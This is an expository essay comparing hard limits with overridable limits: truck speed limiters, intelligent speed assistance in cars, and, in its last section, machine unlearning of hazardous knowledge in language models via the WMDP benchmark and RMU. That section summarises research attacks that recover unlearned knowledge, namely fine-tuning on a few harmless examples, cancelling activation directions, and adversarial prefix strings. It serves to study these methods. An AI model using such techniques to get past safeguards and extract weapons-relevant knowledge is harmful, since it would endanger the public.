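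People can consider what happened when they apply a penalty. A driver in an emergency may decide that a fine is worth paying, a police officer may let the driver go, and a court may accept the excuse. All of them know things about the emergency that nobody could have known when the legislature wrote the rule. A fixed setting in an engine computer applies regardless of what they know.

The limiter also applies to careful drivers who would never have exceeded 105 km/h, but it makes very little difference to them. It is a serious drawback for drivers who have a good reason to speed.

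*Safety Regulations and the Charter* (2015), a second Double Aspect post, argued that the court had missed what was unusual about the case. Lauwers defended the legislature's right to draw a bright line, such as a fixed speed limit, but the truckers didn't object to a fixed limit. They wanted to be able to break it occasionally, as drivers can when only the police enforce it. According to the post, the judgment didn't answer whether a court could find a law defective because it left no way to disobey it. The post predicted that the question would return with self-driving cars, such as Google's test cars, which kept a lawful, safe distance from the vehicle ahead and had other drivers cut into the gap.

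His contrast goes too far in saying that people cannot break a limit enforced by a device at all, since Michaud's own limiter was set at 109.4. An owner with the password can get around the limit in a few minutes, but not in the two seconds before a collision. This kind of limiter is therefore fairly weak against planned evasion but very effective at stopping a driver from accelerating past the limit in an emergency, which is close to the reverse of what a legislature would want.

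### The American proposals

In the United States the argument was about whether to have a mandate at all. The American Trucking Associations, which represents larger carriers, and a group of ten trucking companies had petitioned for one. In September 2016 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets standards for new vehicles, proposed a mandate. The proposal would have required new vehicles over 26,000 pounds to come with a limiter and interstate carriers to keep it on for the life of the vehicle.

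The agencies analysed settings of 60, 65 and 68 mph. FMCSA and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025), the notice that ended the proposal, gives their estimates. At 65 mph the rule would save 63 to 214 lives a year, worth $716 million to $2.4 billion, and $848 million in fuel and emissions. Annual costs ranged from $209 million to $1.561 billion, depending on the setting. On these figures a 65 mph limit was worth having, because even the lowest estimate of its benefits, $1.564 billion, slightly exceeds the highest cost for any setting.

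But the estimate covered only how severe crashes would be, because the agencies could not work out how many crashes slower trucks would avoid or cause. If limiters caused enough extra crashes, the benefit could shrink or disappear.

FMCSA revived the idea on its own in May 2022. This time it planned to require trucking companies to limit the speed of trucks whose engine computers could already do so, and it would set the maximum speed later. The public sent 15,638 comments, of which about 300 gave some support and more than 15,000 included objections.

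Comments come from people who care enough to write, so they aren't a representative sample. Still, the issue matters more to drivers than to the companies that employ them. In a 2024 industry survey presented in *Trucking 101* (Murray, 2025), drivers ranked speed limiters fifth among their concerns, while the issue didn't appear in the companies' top ten.

### Who wanted the rule

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents self-employed truckers, led the opposition. It argued that slower trucks would obstruct other traffic, and that longer hours on the road would tire drivers and cut the income of those paid by the mile. It also said that dangerous speeds are often far below any limiter's setting, and it wanted better training and enforcement instead. Farm groups worried that limiters would delay time-sensitive deliveries.

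Safety groups wanted the rule because slower trucks hit less hard. One of them, Road Safe America, was founded by the parents of Cullum Owings, who died when a speeding truck ran into his car in slow traffic. FreightWaves' *Truck safety groups push Congress for speed limiter mandate* lists J.B. Hunt and Knight-Swift among the large fleets that supported limiters through the Trucking Alliance. The American Trucking Associations supported limiters with conditions, and from 2019 it favoured a limit of 65 mph for most trucks and 70 mph for those with automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control.

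The large fleets that asked for regulation had already invested in limiters, according to FreightWaves' *Feds axe truck speed limiter mandate citing data gaps*. A mandate would have cost them little and slowed down their competitors. After the withdrawal, OOIDA's executive vice president, Lewie Pugh, told Trucking Dive that the proposal had been "big corporations trying to use big government to undercut small businesses". The agencies themselves had estimated that the rule could reduce small operators' profits.

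The division was less clear than Pugh suggested. United Parcel Service, a very large company, raised the same concerns as the independents about congestion and speed differences, and Michigan's transport department also raised the concern about speed differences. In any case, a company's motive for supporting a rule isn't evidence of whether the rule would prevent crashes.

### Speed differences between cars and trucks

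The most common objection was that trucks moving more slowly than the cars around them would cause crashes. OOIDA's *Differential Speed Limits Make Roads Less Safe* (2018) cites a finding that a vehicle travelling 10 mph below the limit has 227 percent more interactions with other vehicles than one moving with traffic.

A simple model makes that figure plausible. Let *k* be the number of cars per mile going the same way as the truck, *u* the truck's speed and *v* the speed of a car. The number of cars that pass the truck, or that the truck passes, in an hour is:

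$$N = k \times \text{average of } |v - u|$$

Suppose cars average 70 mph and their speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 mph. A truck going 70 mph differs from the cars by 3.2 mph on average, while a truck going 60 mph differs by about 10 mph. With 20 cars per mile, the faster truck has 64 encounters an hour and the slower one has 200, about three times as many.

Most of these encounters are ordinary overtaking, though, and slower trucks have advantages of their own. Srivastava, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Implications of Truck Regulations*, give the standard formula for stopping distance:

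$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Here *v* is the truck's speed, *t* the driver's reaction time and *b* the braking rate. If *t* is 1.5 seconds and *b* is 4 metres per second squared, a truck needs about 169 metres to stop from 70 mph and 130 metres from 60. It also has 27 percent less kinetic energy at 60 than at 70. So the physics supports arguments on both sides, and only crash data can show which effect is larger.

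Most of the data comes from split speed limits, which are lower for trucks than for cars. Eight states had them when Srivastava and colleagues wrote. These data are indirect evidence about limiters, because truckers can exceed a posted limit.

A 2004 federal study, which Srivastava and colleagues summarise, compared nine states during the 1990s. Virginia switched from split to uniform speed limits, while Arkansas and Idaho switched the other way. Virginia did worse than Arkansas but better than Idaho, relative to the number of crashes expected without a switch. The study found no consistent effect on safety.

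Earlier work suggests that split limits may change the kind of crash more than the number. Harkey and Mera's comparison of 26 sites in 11 states, as described by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), found that cars ran into the backs of trucks more often under split limits, but other collisions between cars and trucks made up a larger share under uniform limits. The University of Arkansas' *Study Shows Speed Limit Differentials Compromise Highway Safety* reports that researchers there opposed speed differences, though they agreed that slower trucks brake and manoeuvre better.

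Srivastava and colleagues found that, among ten Midwestern states, the three with split limits had higher average truck crash rates. Cars also struck trucks from behind at a substantially higher rate in those three states. On individual highways, however, crash rates under split limits were lower on Interstates 70, 80 and 90 and higher on Interstate 75. The comparison depends heavily on Illinois, where split limits apply only in certain counties, including those around Chicago, and Chicago's traffic could raise crash rates under any speed limit. The researchers called their results inconclusive.

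Safety advocates answer the truckers by pointing to the lack of a clear effect. Streetsblog USA's *The GOP Wants to Ban Speed Limiters on Deadly Big Rigs* (2023) quotes one who dismissed the danger as "speculative and hypothetical", and cites a 2018 literature review in which multiple studies found that split speed limits made no difference to collision risk. That is a fair reply to anyone who says limiters are certain to cause crashes, but it doesn't show that they are harmless, because a small effect is hard to detect in data this messy.

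The size of the speed difference probably matters too. In Ontario, the share of trucks struck from behind barely rose after the mandate, but the limiter allows 105 km/h on highways with a limit of 100, so a limited truck can keep up with any car that obeys the law. Montana lets cars drive at 80 mph, so a truck limited to 65 would be 15 mph slower than cars driving at the limit. Ontario's results are weak evidence about the effect of a gap that wide.

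UC ITS's *The Costs and Gains of Raising Truck Speed Limits* notes that states have been moving towards uniform limits and calls the evidence mixed. Idaho has since ended its split limit, according to OOIDA's magazine Land Line.

### The withdrawal

On 24 July 2025 FMCSA and NHTSA withdrew both the 2016 proposal and the 2022 plan. They said the safety case was not clear enough, though they had not found that limiters were dangerous. The main reason they gave was that they still could not estimate how many crashes the rule would prevent or cause, and the public comments had not resolved this.

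They also argued that their old estimate of the rule's benefit was out of date. Automatic emergency braking can prevent some of the crashes in which a truck hits the vehicle ahead, which would leave fewer for limiters to prevent. This is a reasonable argument for lowering the estimate but a weaker one for withdrawing the rule, because fewer than half of new heavy trucks had such brakes in 2020, and trucks without them will be on the road for years.

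Another reason was that slower trucks carry less freight in the same hours. A driver who would otherwise average 70 mph, and who already drives for as long as the law allows, covers 7 percent less distance at 65 mph. Companies might then put more trucks on the road, which would add costs and expose other drivers to more truck traffic. The agencies had not accounted for this in 2016. They also could not estimate the delays to other road users, or say how the costs would fall on farmers and others with urgent deliveries.

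Better data would not remove the remaining objections. Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, and the agencies accepted that a limiter rule might conflict with current law. All three proposed settings were below the posted limits on rural interstates in more than half the states, so a federally required limiter would in effect have overruled those states.

The decision was also political. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had announced it in June as part of a "pro-trucker package" and called the rule "absurd". The American Trucking Associations told Trucking Dive that it had expected the withdrawal, which fitted the administration's deregulatory agenda. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that opponents of limiters have also backed a bill in Congress to prevent a federal mandate.

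The withdrawal did not remove speed limiters from any truck. As the agencies pointed out, all recently built heavy trucks come with one, and owners may still use it.

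## Speed assistance in cars: warning, override and hard limit compared

A truck limiter has one setting for every road, so a truck set at 105 km/h can still pass a school at 80. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA), called intelligent speed adaptation in older research, follows the speed limit of each road. One form only warns the driver, another holds the car back unless the driver overrides it, and a third holds the car back with no override. All three leave the engine's power intact and can work in the same car on the same roads, so they are a good way to compare warning drivers about a limit with enforcing it.

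The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the EU Road Safety Policy Framework* (2026) estimates that excessive or inappropriate speed plays a part in 10 to 15 percent of all crashes and around 30 percent of fatal ones. In many EU countries, fewer than half of drivers obey the limit on city roads. A pedestrian hit at 30 km/h has a 90 percent chance of surviving, compared with 20 percent at 50 km/h.

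### How ISA works

An ISA system can find the local speed limit by looking up the car's satellite position in a digital map or by reading road signs with a camera. Each method covers some of the other's gaps, since a map may not include roadworks that began this morning and a camera can't read a sign hidden behind a truck. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for ISA in the EU, describes the combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the most reliable. If the map and a numerical sign on the road show different limits, the sign takes precedence.

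What happens next depends on the form. Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2008), in *Speed Limit Adherence and its Effect on Road Safety and Climate Change*, define three:

| Form | At the speed limit | Can the driver go faster? | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The car warns the driver | Yes, by ignoring the warning | Behavioural restriction with a reminder |
| Voluntary | The system holds back the engine, and perhaps applies the brakes | Yes, by overriding it at will | Enforced limit with an override |
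| Mandatory | Same as voluntary | No | Enforced limit without an override |

The name "voluntary" is slightly misleading, since this form comes on whenever the driver starts the car, and the driver has to opt out.

### The Leeds trials

The most detailed evidence on how people drive with the voluntary form comes from Britain. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) describes four trials that the University of Leeds and the engineering company MIRA ran for the Department for Transport, using 20 cars. Two trials took place in and around Leeds, a large city, and two in Leicestershire, a mostly rural area with small towns. In each area, one trial used private motorists and the other used fleet drivers, most of whom worked for local councils.

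Each driver had a car for six months. ISA was off for the first month to give a baseline, on for the next four, and off again for the last. The cars carried a map of speed limits for the local area and the national trunk roads. Drivers could override the system by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator all the way down. The cars recorded data ten times a second over 570,660 km, including 352,109 km with ISA on. The analysis covers 79 drivers, 44 men and 35 women.

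With ISA on, drivers covered a significantly smaller share of their distance above the limit on 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph roads. The change was not significant on 20 mph roads, or on 60 mph roads, where the shape of the road had already prevented most speeding. ISA reduced the highest speeds much more than the average speed and had little effect on driving below the limit. Many cars travelled just under or just over the limit. They could exceed it slightly on flat roads and descents because the engineers had set the cut-off high enough for a car to reach the limit uphill.

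Drivers overrode the system most on 70 mph roads. Overriding was more common among young drivers, men, and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed. Private motorists overrode the system slightly more than fleet drivers overall, but fleet drivers overrode it more on 70 mph roads. Lai and colleagues saw a general tendency for "those who need it most to use it least". This is a serious weakness in an override that drivers can use freely, because speeding falls less than average among the drivers who cause the most concern.

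When the researchers switched ISA off for the last month, speeding rose again. Some of the trials showed a lasting improvement, but across all four, speeding was no lower in the last month than in the first, so four months of driving within the limit had not created a reliable habit.

Cheng had worried that such machines might weaken people's self-discipline, but the Leeds drivers seem to have gone back towards their old behaviour without becoming worse. That is mildly reassuring, although they could always override the machine, so they never had to rely on it completely.

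In questionnaires, drivers reported fewer lapses, errors and violations as the trial went on, and these numbers kept falling after ISA was switched off. They also reported less intention to speed at the end than at the beginning. But their recorded speeds showed no overall improvement between the first and last months. The recorded speeds are better evidence of whether a limit has a lasting effect.

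Most drivers considered ISA safer than ordinary driving, but they felt at greater risk when overtaking or moving with fast traffic. This resembles the truckers' argument about emergency acceleration, even though these drivers could override the system. Still, 56 percent approved of making every driver use ISA, and 54 percent were willing to have a voluntary system in their own car. The private motorists had answered newspaper advertisements, so they may have been more open to the idea than drivers in general.

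### Estimating the effect on crashes

Seventy-nine drivers have far too few crashes in six months for a useful comparison. Carsten and colleagues therefore predicted the effect of ISA from the recorded speeds. They compared how fast people drove with and without it, and used established relationships between speed and crash risk to estimate how much the risk would change on each type of road. They then applied those changes to the accidents that had happened on each type of road from 2002 to 2006. In outline, the calculation is:

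$$\text{share of accidents saved} = p \sum_j w_j (1 - R_j)$$

Here *p* is the share of vehicles with ISA, *w_j* is the share of injury accidents on road type *j*, and *R_j* is the risk there with ISA divided by the risk without it. Suppose 60 percent of injury accidents happen on town roads, where ISA lowers the risk by 10 percent, and 40 percent on fast roads, where it lowers the risk by 20 percent. If half of all vehicles have ISA, injury accidents fall by 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 7 percent.

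The researchers also estimated how many fatal accidents each form would prevent between 2010 and 2070 if manufacturers introduced it gradually:

| Form | Injury accidents saved if every vehicle had it | Fatal accidents saved, 2010–2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 2.7% | 9% |
| Voluntary | 12.0% | 25% |
| Mandatory | 28.9% | 44% |

By these estimates, a warning prevents less than a tenth as many injury accidents as a hard limit, and letting drivers override the limit removes nearly three-fifths of its benefit. But the estimates are predictions rather than crash counts, and only the voluntary estimate directly uses driving recorded in the British trials.

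Nobody in those trials drove a car with mandatory ISA. Carsten and colleagues inferred its effect from the times when drivers had not overridden the voluntary system. Drivers had little reason to override it when traffic or bends were already slowing them, so those times probably include more slow driving than a hard limit would produce, which would exaggerate the benefit. However, a stricter device might do better than the trial cars, which could creep over the limit. To estimate the effect of advisory ISA, the researchers adjusted their figures using LAVIA, a French project that had tested both warnings and voluntary ISA.

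The mandatory estimate also looks high compared with the European Commission's figure of 10 to 15 percent for crashes involving excessive or inappropriate speed. The two figures come from different places and periods, and a speed-risk model can count crashes that nobody would have recorded as speed-related. Still, the gap is a reason to trust the ranking of the three forms more than the exact percentages. The calculation also leaves out any crashes that a hard limit might cause.

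The other predicted benefits were smaller. On 70 mph roads, voluntary ISA would cut carbon dioxide emissions per kilometre by 3.4 percent and mandatory ISA by 5.8 percent. On slower roads, Carsten and colleagues concluded that ISA would make no real difference to emissions.

### City fleets in New York and London

New York City has tested a stricter kind of ISA on its own vehicles. According to newmobility.news' *Could satellite speed control become EU’s next road-safety battle?* (2026), the city manages the system centrally. The device stops a vehicle from accelerating past the enforced limit, but it doesn't apply the brakes, and it allows a short emergency override.

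The trial covered 500 vehicles of 23 types, including trucks and school buses, which drove 2.9 million miles. The European Transport Safety Council's summary, *New York trial confirms ISA effectiveness* (2024), reports that vehicles with ISA spent 64 percent less time travelling more than 11 mph over the limit than a control group did. On highways and other fast roads, the reduction was 82 percent. The control group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

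The city also put ISA in 158 vehicles that it associated with high-risk driving, based on evidence such as frequent speeding tickets, and speeding fell sharply in these too. In the British trials, the drivers most inclined to speed could get around the limit whenever they liked, whereas New York's drivers could override it only briefly and their employer controlled the device.

A device that prevents acceleration past the limit doesn't end serious speeding altogether, partly because it doesn't brake. A truck that enters a 25 mph zone at 40 is speeding until it slows down. Descents, overrides and errors in the stored limits could also account for some of the remaining speeding.

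London's result looks similar, but the evidence for it is weaker. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, began adding ISA to its commercial vehicles in 2021. Road Safety Awards' *Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) on the TfL fleet* reports 62 percent fewer speeding incidents among about 360 vehicles, but describes no control group. ISA was part of a wider safety programme, so other measures may have contributed. London also counted speeding incidents, whereas New York measured time spent well above the limit.

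The London evaluation is more useful on side effects. Harsh braking, cornering and acceleration did not increase, as they might have if drivers had tried to make up lost time. Journey times hardly changed. The number of trips per vehicle didn't change significantly, which suggests staff weren't avoiding the vehicles with ISA.

### The EU rule

The EU requires intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in new vehicles, but drivers can still exceed the limit. The requirement took effect for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles on 7 July 2024, as the European Commission (2022) announced.

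Manufacturers can choose among four kinds of feedback: a warning sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot, or an automatic reduction in engine power. According to the Council of the European Union, the last works however far down the driver holds the pedal. The law therefore allows manufacturers to fit a fairly strong voluntary system, but a system that only beeps also complies. If every car had only the beep, the British model would predict a reduction in injury accidents closer to 2.7 percent than to 12 percent.

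Drivers must be able to switch ISA off, and it must come back on when they next start the car. A driver who dislikes ISA has to turn it off on every trip, while one who doesn't care will usually leave it on. Switching it back on by hand may not take more steps than switching it off. The rules also prevent manufacturers from using ISA to keep a continuous record of speeding offences.

The European Commission explained in the regulation that it chose this mild approach because signs may be missing, damaged or badly placed, and some limits are complicated or implicit. ISA is therefore a "best-effort" aid, and the driver remains responsible for obeying the law. The regulation also requires manufacturers to report how often drivers switch ISA off or override the limit. These figures should eventually provide much broader evidence than a trial with 79 people.

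In the summer of 2026, several news outlets reported that the EU wanted a much stricter rule. *EU Wants To Slow Down Fast Drivers Using Satellites In Orbit* (Hughes, 2026) gave 2030 as the earliest date for satellite-based limits that drivers could not override. The story came from the Daily Mail, a British newspaper. The Drive repeated the Mail's quotation from an anonymous source, who called the present rule "an interim stage" on the way to fixing the speed of the car.

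A Commission spokesperson told the German magazine auto motor und sport in writing that the Commission was not considering a future version of ISA with a mandatory speed limit for vehicles, according to Karlsson's *Falska ryktet?* (2026). The magazine searched public documents from the Commission, Parliament and Council and found nothing to contradict this. InsideEVs' *The EU Wants To Use Satellites*, one of the articles that spread the story, also acknowledged that there was no official plan.

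The Commission's own publications are consistent with the denial. The vehicle-safety chapter of its February 2026 report lists ISA among the existing requirements, and the next proposals it describes concern vehicle inspections. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) describes the rules that did take effect that July, including emergency brakes that detect pedestrians and cyclists and systems that warn distracted drivers.

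A stricter rule could still come later. In 2013 the Commission rejected a similar press story and said it had no such proposals "in the pipeline", according to The Truth About Cars' *EU Pushes Back Against British Government & Media on "Big Brother" Speed Limiters* (2013). Six years later the EU passed the law that requires ISA, though drivers can override the system. The next obvious opportunity for a change is 2027, when the Commission plans to evaluate the law, a commitment ETSC (2026) welcomed.

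Richard Holden, a British opposition politician, asked whether foreign actors with powerful AI could use such a system to cause chaos. This is a serious concern for any system that sends commands to cars from a central computer. It is less serious if each car reads road signs and its own map, though someone could still tamper with map updates.

### Virginia's repeat offenders

Several American states have decided to impose limiters only on drivers with a record of dangerous speeding. Virginia started first. Drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, Hurd (2026) writes in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* that about 100 people there had received a device by November after a conviction for reckless driving.

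The device connects to the car's computer and prevents the driver from accelerating past the local limit. It cannot brake or stop the engine. Offenders must have one in every car they have permission to drive, which prevents the simplest workaround, switching cars. Tampering with or removing a device can lead to jail, and one driver has already been in trouble for trying.

Without the device, many of these drivers would face a restriction that is easier to ignore, such as a suspended licence, which many people drive on anyway. Jail prevents that but costs much more. Offenders who can choose between the device and a commute-only licence tend to choose the device. A hard limit can thus leave someone with more freedom than a behavioural restriction, because it blocks only the dangerous part of driving.

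With so few drivers, it may take a long time to tell from crash records whether the programme works. Washington State, New Mexico, Georgia, Illinois and Maryland are introducing similar programmes, and New York City is preparing its own. Legislators in ten other states introduced bills in 2026.

### How much an override should allow

The systems differ greatly in how much freedom they leave the driver:

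| System | How a driver can exceed the limit |
|---|---|
| British trial cars | Press a button or floor the accelerator at any time |
| EU rule | Ignore or override the feedback, or switch ISA off until the next start |
| New York City fleet | Use a short emergency override |
| Virginia | Go up to 5 mph over for 30 seconds, twice per key cycle |
| Cheng's proposal | Use an emergency switch that disables the governor and alerts the police |

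Virginia's override allows at most one minute of speeding per key cycle, the time between switching the car on and switching it off. A determined speeder gains very little from this, but it can still help with overtaking. Cheng's driver is stuck behind a car doing 48 mph on a road with a limit of 55. If passing safely means gaining 60 metres on that car, it takes about 19 seconds at 55 mph and 11 seconds at 60, ignoring the time needed to speed up.

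As with the truck limiters, a little extra speed helps less in a sudden emergency, and a driver who needs 15 mph more cannot get it. Someone who joins several highways on one trip may also use up both overrides before an emergency.

Cheng's switch would allow as much speed as the emergency required. The police could then ask for an explanation, which should discourage drivers from using the switch just because they are late. But somebody has to review each case, and a driver who doesn't fear the penalty can still speed. Virginia's fixed allowance is cheaper to run because nobody has to judge each case, but it is the same whether the emergency is real or an excuse.

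### When the system has the wrong limit

A fixed truck limiter only needs an accurate measure of the truck's own speed. ISA also needs the correct limit, and satellite positioning can place a car on the wrong road. Hurd reports that some of Virginia's drivers have had this problem. He gives the example of a car on a 65 mph highway that the device places on a neighbouring 35 mph street. The override would raise the permitted speed only to 40 mph. It is meant for drivers who have a reason to exceed a correctly identified limit, so it does little when the device has the wrong limit.

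The device's lack of control over the brakes is an advantage here. Braking the car from 65 to 35 on a busy highway could cause the kind of crash the device is meant to prevent. But without the brakes, it also can't slow a driver who enters a lower-speed zone too fast.

Such errors are common enough to matter. Newmobility.news reports road tests by Thatcham Research, a British centre funded by motor insurers. The worst car had the correct limit for 91.3 percent of the distance driven, just above the EU's threshold for approval, but it was right only 74.3 percent of the time where the limit changed. The best car scored 98.39 percent by distance and 90.3 percent at changes.

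Measuring accuracy by distance makes the systems look better because a car can drive for many miles under one limit without having to detect a new one. On a trip with 40 changes of limit, the worst car would get about ten wrong and the best about four. Accuracy also matters most when the limit changes, for instance where a fast road enters a village.

Any form of ISA allows speeding if the system's limit is too high. A limit that is too low does more harm in stricter systems. A warning system beeps needlessly, a voluntary system makes the driver press a button to override it, and a mandatory system keeps the car at the wrong speed. Errors that are merely annoying in an advisory system could therefore be dangerous in a mandatory one. Frequent false warnings also teach drivers to ignore ISA or switch it off.

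Motorways are the easiest place to avoid these errors because they have fewer junctions and clearer limits. A hard limit might also add the most there, since the British drivers overrode ISA most often on 70 mph roads. But better enforcement can reduce speeding a good deal without changing the car. According to Dutch figures cited by newmobility.news, only 52 percent of traffic obeyed the daytime limit of 100 km/h on motorway sections where the limit used to be 130, compared with 80 percent on 100 km/h motorways where cameras measured average speed over a distance.

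## Unlearning: removing knowledge from a trained model

The vehicle cases all leave the engine as powerful as it was. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a language model after it has been trained. If it works, someone who gets past the model's refusals and the provider's filters finds nothing useful.

Researchers first took up unlearning for privacy reasons, because European law lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Deleting that data from a model is much harder than deleting it from a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that an administrator can find and erase a database entry, but nobody can locate a single training document in a model's weights. The surest way to remove the document's influence is to take it out of the training data and train a new model, which often costs too much for today's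 large models. Unlearning methods are meant to achieve a similar result at a lower cost.

### Measuring dangerous knowledge

To tell whether unlearning has worked, researchers need to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that most later work uses, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its multiple-choice questions have four options each, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25 percent. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning. An earlier version had 4,157 questions.

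The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and consultants wrote them about knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as an early step towards it or one component of it. They removed any question they considered sensitive in itself, which left a private set of 122 biology questions that were too hazardous to release. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the private ones.

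A low score on WMDP means that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help much with a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence that the model could help, since building a weapon also takes planning and reasoning that a quiz doesn't test. Researchers usually also run MMLU, a general exam of roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to check whether unlearning has damaged the model's other knowledge.

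### How RMU works

Along with the benchmark, Li and colleagues published an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer uses these as its input. RMU corrupts the activations at one fairly early layer so that later layers can't use them, but only when the text is about the dangerous subject.

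1. The developer collects a forget set of text on the dangerous subject and a retain set of harmless text. For biology, the forget set was the research papers behind the WMDP questions. The retain set was Wikipedia articles.
2. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.
3. A program picks a random direction for the activations and keeps it fixed from then on.
4. Training pushes the activations for forget text towards a point far out in that direction, and holds the activations for retain text where they were in the frozen copy.

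Training does this by making the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible, averaged over many texts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2$$

- **x_f** is a text from the forget set and **x_r** one from the retain set. **L_f** and **L_r** are their lengths in tokens, and **t** is one token.
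- **M_new(t)** is the list of activations for that token in the model under training, and **M_old(t)** is the same list in the frozen copy.
- **u** is the random direction, a vector of length 1, and **c** sets how far out the target lies.
- The double bars with the square measure the squared distance between two lists of numbers.
- **α** (alpha) sets how much weight the harmless text gets.

Suppose each token had only two activations instead of thousands. Let **u** be (0.6, 0.8) and *c* be 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token from a virology paper with activations (1, 2) then adds 25 + 36 = 61 to the loss, and training will move it towards the target. If a token from a gardening article drifts from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the squared distance is only 0.01. But the loss multiplies this by α, which Li and colleagues set to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so the drift adds 12 to the loss and training will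 push the token strongly back.

RMU takes little compute because it changes the weights of only three layers. An earlier version steered the activations in a direction meant to make them resemble those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that the direction made no difference. The method worked because it made the activations much larger than normal, which the later layers couldn't process. This seems to disrupt the model's use of the knowledge more than it erases the knowledge.

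### The scores in 2024

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open-weight models that were strong for their size at the time. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
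| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Scores on dangerous knowledge fell most of the way to chance, while scores on general knowledge dropped by at most two points. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B, and lowered its MMLU score by between 6.9 and 17.4 points.

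But the MMLU average hides the damage, because virology and computer security are only two of its 57 subjects. Their questions are introductory, the kind a nursing student or an office IT manager might ask. After unlearning, two of the three models scored at about chance in virology. Li and colleagues found similar damage when they tried to remove economics, physics and law from Zephyr-7B. Removing law lowered its score on international and professional law from 56.7 to 27.8 percent, but also lowered its score on jurisprudence, which they had hoped to keep, from 71.3 to 37.0 percent.

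They didn't try to remove knowledge of chemistry, because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the loss. They also thought that biology suited unlearning better than computer security. Few people need a chatbot that knows the history of bioweapons programmes, but defenders of computer networks need most of what attackers know. For such users, they proposed letting approved professionals work with the unedited model.

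### Hidden or gone

Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge was really gone. They ran a program that searches for a string of odd characters to get a model to answer a forbidden question. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing.

"The WMDP Benchmark", which introduced RMU, also reported evidence against removal: an unlearned model's score recovered after fine-tuning on the computer-security forget set. The paper set this problem aside because RMU was designed for hosted models. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model can unlearn the dangerous subject again before deploying the customer's version, but this is impossible for a model that people have already downloaded.

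Bogen and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" covers two aims. Removal takes the influence of some training data out of the weights, while suppression keeps certain content out of the model's answers. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A model retrained without any pictures of Spiderman might still draw something very like him, because models combine what they have learned in new ways. A model can also stop giving an answer that its weights still contain. RMU's low scores could result from either removal or suppression, and a quiz can't show which.

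Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, set out to settle this for RMU. They attacked the unlearned Zephyr-7B in several ways, and for comparison attacked a copy that they had trained to refuse questions on the same subjects. These are the scores on WMDP biology, where the original model had 64.4 percent:

| Attack | After RMU | After refusal training |
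|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | 61.6 | 57.0 |
| Cancelling certain directions in the activations | 64.7 | 50.7 |
| A specially built string of text before the question | 53.9 | 49.0 |

The ten examples came from a retain set, which covers related but harmless subjects such as general biology, and shared no material with the forget set. The model couldn't have learned the answers from them, yet training on them restored 92 percent of the score it had lost and lowered its MMLU score by less than two points. The knowledge must still have been in the weights. The other two attacks changed no weights, so they could only have used knowledge that was already there.

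All three attacks also recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the one trained to refuse. RMU did better in a different test, which tries to read the answer from activations in the middle of the model. That test scored 48.2 percent on the refusing model and 31.8 percent on the unlearned one. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, as refusal training does.

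Putting the special string in front of the question restored the model's score and its ability to hold a conversation, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident. An attacker would have had to do more work to get reliable instructions from it.

### Recovering facts by training on other facts

When a model regains a fact after being trained on it, an ordinary relearning test cannot show whether the training uncovered old knowledge or taught the fact afresh. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a way to distinguish the two.

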